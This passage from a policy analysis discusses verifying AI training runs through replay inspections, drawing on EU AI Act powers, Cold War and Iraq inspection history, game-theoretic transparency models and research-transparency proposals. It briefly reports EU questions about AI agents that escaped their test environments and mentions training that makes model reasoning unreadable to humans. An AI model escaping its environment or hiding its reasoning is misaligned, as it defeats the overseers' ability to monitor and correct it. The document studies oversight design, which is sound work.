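The act also limits authorities to requesting strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*. A developer could cite these rules to justify offering a replay verdict instead of a copy of its training text. But in proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can disclose a business secret if it finds an overriding interest, after giving the secret's owner at least a week to object. *Article 78* also permits the Commission to share confidential information with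 regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately.

Before these powers took effect on August 2, 2026, the Commission depended on voluntary offers. In May, a spokesperson gave no details when asked how the Commission would secure access to an OpenAI model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to August 29. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring. The other covered copyright and went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

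Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, whereas Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives that number for both groups combined. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and notes that a request doesn't establish a violation.

In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that officials were still analyzing the companies' earlier replies and had learned of some incidents from the press. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Similar facilities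 could one day host the machines used to replay training runs, but the Commission has not announced any plan to do this.

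## Inspection as espionage, and why leading and lagging developers weigh it differently

Even where the law permits a replay, governments and developers will agree to one only if they expect to gain more than they risk. One risk is that the inspectors come to spy. Governments have raised this objection to arms inspections since the early Cold War, sometimes with good reason and sometimes as a pretext.

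### Moscow, Baghdad and Geneva

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic readings from an underground test could look like those from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* reports that in 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had reduced its request to seven a year, and the Soviet Union was again talking of two or three. A press report from that spring, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years.

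The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his offer to allow inspections on July 15, according to *338. Editorial Note* in the records published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The treaty signed three weeks later banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

Fear of spying can't fully explain this outcome. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the talks, observed that Moscow now seemed to think three inspections a year would do it no harm, and four more would probably have made little difference. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy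 administration officials also disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev mainly wanted a treaty that would isolate China. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) finds that technical doubts, domestic pressure to resume testing and the contest for public opinion all caused trouble in the earlier test-ban talks of 1958 to 1961.

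The evidence of spying is much stronger for Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM searched the country for banned weapons. In January 1999, American officials confirmed that they had intercepted Iraqi security communications while helping UNSCOM. The Arms Control Association reports that the Americans passed on the intercepted material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. In March, Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence had also placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge.

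UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, had already denied that his staff were spies, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Butler, his predecessor and the UN Secretary-General all denied knowing of the second operation. An American spokesman told CBS News that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to overthrow the Iraqi government. Officials also blamed Iraq for using the same organizations to guard its weapons and its regime.

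That overlap is central to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the American political scientists Coe and Vaynman. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either could help the people plotting to overthrow him, so Iraq obstructed the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

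Iraq had also given reason for some of the suspicion by concealing most of its biological weapons program until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman cite later research that found no evidence for a popular alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had such weapons. A replay verifier could make the same mistake as the American officials and take a prover's fear of theft as evidence of a violation.

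The third dispute concerned companies as well as governments. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to create one. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that his government could not support the text. He argued that inspections would do little to expose cheats and would endanger defense research and confidential business information. The American drug industry's trade association had long opposed routine visits because its members feared that a trained visitor could learn how a company makes a drug from seeing the production line or sampling the microbes, and that an unfounded accusation could ruin a company's reputation.

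Trial inspections were more encouraging. In the 1990s Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Brazil and other countries held practice inspections at vaccine plants and similar sites, and generally reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. However, the visitors came from friendly governments and were not trying to steal anything, so the trials are weak evidence of how well managed access would work against a hostile intelligence service. The need to protect secret defense work may have contributed to the protocol's failure as much as the need to protect drug companies' secrets. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small plant capable of producing germs. The United States called both projects defensive, but inspectors might have asked awkward questions about them.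 Daley also attributes the protocol's failure partly to disputes over export controls.

Biology is also unusually hard to inspect. Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (2023) by Vaynman and Volpe to compare a missile silo, which has one purpose and stays in one place, with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons. An AI cluster lies between the two. Its size and electricity use make it conspicuous, but the same chips can serve customers, scientists and an army.

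### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why states keep paying for arms races that they could avoid by agreement. One state, A, monitors another, B, which might arm in secret. Let τ be the probability that monitoring exposes an attempt to arm before it succeeds. An agreement that depends on B's cooperation needs

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

If the level of monitoring is below τ_min, A would miss too much cheating to deter B. If it is above τ_max, A would learn so much about B that it could do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it knows. If monitoring reveals military secrets quickly, τ_max is lower than τ_min and no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

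The lower limit comes from B's temptation to cheat:

δ · [λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ δ · λ · (W_armed − V_caught) − k

An attempt to arm costs B k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. W_armed is what B could then gain in a conflict, and V_caught is what B would get if A punished it. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding the arms race, so it is the most B can lose by cheating. B loses S if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become visible, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The factor δ, slightly below one, reduces the weight of future gains.

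The upper limit requires that the agreement be worth more than what the two sides could get by abandoning it:

1 + δ · W_A(τ) − k + δ · [λ · W_armed + (1 − λ) · V_none] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

W_A(τ) is what A could gain by attacking or arming with the information it has collected, so it rises with τ. The terms from −k onwards are what B could gain by shutting out the monitors and then arming, where V_none is what B can expect without an agreement if the attempt fails. The 1 is the value at stake in the current period, and the right side is the total value over all periods. If the left side is larger, no division of the benefits can keep both states in the agreement.

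If monitoring reveals only whether B is arming, some agreement is always possible, however tempting cheating is, because with perfect monitoring neither state is militarily worse off than it would be without the agreement. In replay, better confidentiality therefore also helps the verifier, since a prover with less to fear can accept closer checks.

The historical evidence fits the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship being built for years, whereas a factory for civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Checking factories and army stocks would have required inspectors, and Britain refused them partly because its own stocks were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Later, satellites helped make the first American and Soviet limits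 on long-range missiles possible without inspectors.

The INF Treaty is the best test because negotiators first failed and then succeeded in agreeing on inspections for the same missiles. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept such visits to their own factories either. In the second round, the United States proposed inspecting one factory with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of others. Both sides accepted a version of this, even though it left the Soviet Union some room to hide violations.

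### Rival explanations

The INF case also shows a weakness in the theory. Soviet leaders changed their minds partly because they concluded that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening the country much. If leaders can reassess the danger this way, it is hard to measure the trade-off independently of the politics it is supposed to explain.

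Daley gives a more political account, drawn from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, scientists pointed out that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle its signal. The effect was real, but opponents of the ban assumed that a cheat could easily dig and hide such a cavity, while supporters emphasized the difficulties. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have influence only because one state won't accept the monitoring that would satisfy the other state's hawks.

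Both explanations can be true. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying restricts access, restricted access leaves doubts, and domestic critics use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. One unexplained mismatch in a replay could start this loop.

Other writers put less weight on monitoring. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have served several aims at once, including disarmament, stability and military advantage. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, sees opposed goals as the main obstacle, because the United States wants to preserve the international order while China and Russia want to change it. Coe and Vaynman already assume that the two states' interests conflict. Rivals can still gain by avoiding the cost of an arms race, but that gain won't persuade a state that expects to win.

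### A leader and a follower six months behind

A simpler model shows how the trade-off might look for replay. A developer, or the state behind it, should join if

B + p · G > p · L

B is the benefit of knowing that the other side is also restraining itself, and p is the chance that an inspection leaks secrets. L is the loss if the party's own secrets leak, and G is the gain if it learns the other side's. B, L and G are in months of lead.

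Suppose the follower is six months behind. If it learns everything the leader knows, the leader loses its six months. The follower may know a few tricks worth half a month to the leader. If the chance of a leak is 20% in each direction, the result is:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from a leak (p · L) | 1.2 months | 0.1 months |
| Expected gain from inspecting the other side (p · G) | 0.1 months | 1.2 months |
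| Smallest benefit of restraint that makes joining worthwhile | 1.1 months | −1.1 months |

The follower would join even if restraint set it back by up to 1.1 months, because it could expect to gain more time than it lost by inspecting the leader. The leader therefore can't tell from the follower's enthusiasm whether the follower wants restraint or a chance to spy. A successful theft also weakens the agreement, since a follower that has caught up has less reason to stay in it. This is the same problem as Coe and Vaynman's upper limit on transparency.

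The 20% is arbitrary. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has published guesses for a broader arrangement called Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates that about 14% of algorithmic progress would leak if researchers and auditors had to stay inside a sealed data center, about 47% if they could leave and publish redacted reports, and 67% if almost all research were public. If these figures are used as leak chances in the simple model, restraint would have to be worth at least 0.8, 2.6 and 3.7 months to the leader, respectively. The group calls its guesses very rough and says its members are not security experts. The guesses also cover the whole research process, so a replay room where nobody sees any code should leak less.

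A six-month lead may also be worth far more than half a year of sales. Daley warns that the leader would have no incentive to accept monitoring if a large lead could become a permanent and decisive advantage. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need an agreement if strict export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights preserved its lead. Such a leader would compare replay with an option without inspectors.

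### When the leader gains and the follower refuses

The benefit B can reverse these positions. Suppose the leader wants to stop for three months to test a dangerous model. Without an agreement, the follower would use the pause to halve the gap, so verified restraint is worth three months to the leader. The leader should then join if the chance of a leak is below about 55%. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that any state that restrains itself alone may weaken its own AI industry and still face the same dangers from other countries' systems.

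A limit on new training runs could keep the follower behind permanently. If it counted that as a loss of two months, the 1.1 months it expected to gain from spying would not persuade it to join. It would probably ask for something more, such as access to chips or a higher limit until it caught up.

Inspection can also expose weakness. In the 1930s, Britain feared that if France saw how empty British stores were, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. A lagging AI developer might have fewer working chips than its investors or allies believe, or might have obtained some by breaking export controls. Replay would also put the developer's training data on the machine, and that data might include text generated by the leading developer's model. Any of these discoveries could harm the lagging developer more than revealing its few technical tricks.

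The verifier may learn secrets even from pass-or-fail results. Daley notes that a series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of idle or broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. The verifier could combine the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use. It could also keep them until better AI systems could extract more from them, so a government has to estimate what a rival might infer years later.

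### How long a training secret keeps its value

The leader's loss depends on how soon the follower would have found the same methods anyway. *Open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough indication of how long this takes. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about a year. In October 2025, using a broader measure, it put the average lag at about three months. These figures measure performance, which depends on chips and data as well as methods, and a follower can match a result without knowing how the leader achieved it.

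Knowing that something is possible can be a large part of the secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later and published its main method. Once a company publishes such a method, an inspector who sees it in a rival's code learns only that the rival uses it too.

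Employees also carry methods between companies. California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory. Even if researchers take no files with them, they remember which experiments failed. Their moves spread knowledge quickly within the United States and more slowly to China, so a Chinese inspector may pose a greater risk than an American one.

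Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee. Both accusers are competitors with an interest in tighter export controls. If the accusations are accurate, a follower can already obtain part of what it might hope to steal from an inspection. But the answers don't reveal the leader's training code or how to train a model more cheaply.

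Only the loss that replay adds should count against it. If half the leader's advantage would disappear through hiring, publications and distillation before the follower could use what it had stolen, a leak would shorten the lead by three months instead of six. The leader would then need a benefit of only 0.5 months at a 20% risk. But some advantages probably last longer, such as those from a detailed data mixture or custom kernels that took years to develop. Leads may also become more valuable as progress accelerates. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post by a METR researcher, points out that if AI capabilities grow fast enough, even a small lead could soon become an overwhelming advantage.

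### Reciprocal, neutral and delayed inspections

Plan A relies on reciprocal inspection, which the blog post *Introducing Plan A* describes as both countries auditing chip factories and AI companies. Reciprocity gives each side a way to retaliate and makes the arrangement easier to defend at home, but the leader still has more to lose. Such arrangements can survive open spying. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence officers, and that both governments quietly accepted this.

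Neutral inspectors could in principle remove the trade-off, because they would see the secrets but tell the other side only whether the prover had complied. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency to monitor national regulators. Under this proposal, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. This would give a lagging country that depends on foreign chips a strong reason to join, but a country that makes its own would have less reason to.

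Coe and Vaynman see two problems with neutral inspectors. A state may doubt that they will report its rival's cheating, and it may fear that the rival has infiltrated them. UNSCOM had help from more than 40 countries, which gave national intelligence services many opportunities to infiltrate it. An AI agency that borrowed experts and equipment from governments or leading companies would be similarly exposed. To avoid this, it would need its own staff and equipment.

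Delaying the replay protects the leader because its secrets go out of date. If the follower is six months behind and the replay takes place three months after the run, a complete leak can save the follower only about three months. If the replay takes place six months after the run, a leak should save the follower almost nothing, and the prover's commitments would still bind it to its original record of the run.

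The drawback is that the verifier may discover a forbidden run only after the prover has finished the model and copied it. Daley argues that such a system provides information but no warning. The two sides could reduce this problem by checking compute use during the run and replaying segments later. This would give some immediate protection to a compute limit, but not to a ban on certain training data.

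Trust in any of these arrangements also depends on whether the prover can confirm what the inspectors collected. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control over information. It would help, for example, if a sensor could record only at a fixed, agreed resolution. To prove that limit, however, the verifier may have to explain how the sensor works, which could teach the prover how to evade it. Daley recommends that both sides start testing equipment together before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but AI is changing too fast for a program of that length.

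### Protecting only the weights and publishing the methods

The parties could also let inspectors see the training methods and concentrate on protecting the weights. This would make replay much simpler, because experts could read the code, investigate mismatches and question the prover's engineers, while guards and limits on outgoing data protected the terabytes of weights. But the inspectors' own country would probably learn the methods. The leader would give its rival an advantage over every other competitor and receive only the agreement in return.

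The AI Futures Project goes further and recommends publishing the methods. Its "total research transparency" proposal would let the public see almost all code, experiments and results from frontier AI research. Weights, some of the training data, some hyperparameters and a few other sensitive items would stay in a database that no person could read. Anyone could buy time on the research computers and run experiments on unfinished models. All outgoing data would be public and limited to about 1 MB per second.

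That limit is much looser than the ones proposed for a replay room. A thief who used the entire flow could steal the hypothetical trillion-weight model's 2 TB of weights in 23 days, but one who could hide data in only 1% of it would need more than six years. The project treats the limit as just one layer of protection.

Plan A accepts that research transparency would let training methods reach secret AI projects, because it considers bad regulation a greater danger and thinks methods are extremely difficult to protect from a determined state. Transparency would let outside scientists check a company's claims about safety, and cheats would find it hard to predict which analyses the public might run. Companies would also have less reason to race. For example, a company would gain little by developing a training method that improved a model's performance but made its reasoning unreadable to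 humans if it had to share the method immediately. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, lists research transparency among Plan A's founding principles.

The METR researcher supports the idea after seeing how confidentiality hinders inspectors. For a report on the risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and couldn't simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail. In METR's first exercise inside a company, one employee worked alone for three weeks and couldn't discuss the results even with his manager. Replay inspectors who received only verdicts would have even less chance to notice a problem they hadn't anticipated.

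*AI 2040 Plan A* expects leading companies and much of the US government to oppose openness. Companies could also avoid research that might make them look bad, since they couldn't keep the results private. A reader commenting on the paper objects that new methods might make already downloaded open-weight models dangerously capable, and that no agreement could recall those copies. The reader also thinks that being first would remain valuable even if everyone could see the method. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes other parts of Plan A but welcomes wider knowledge of how companies train their models.

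Openness would make most of the protections for methods in a replay room unnecessary, but the leader would have to voluntarily give up what it fears an inspector might steal. The METR researcher admits that governments would have to force powerful companies to destroy the value of their intellectual property, and that the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She thinks states are more likely to settle for a limited system based on outside auditors.
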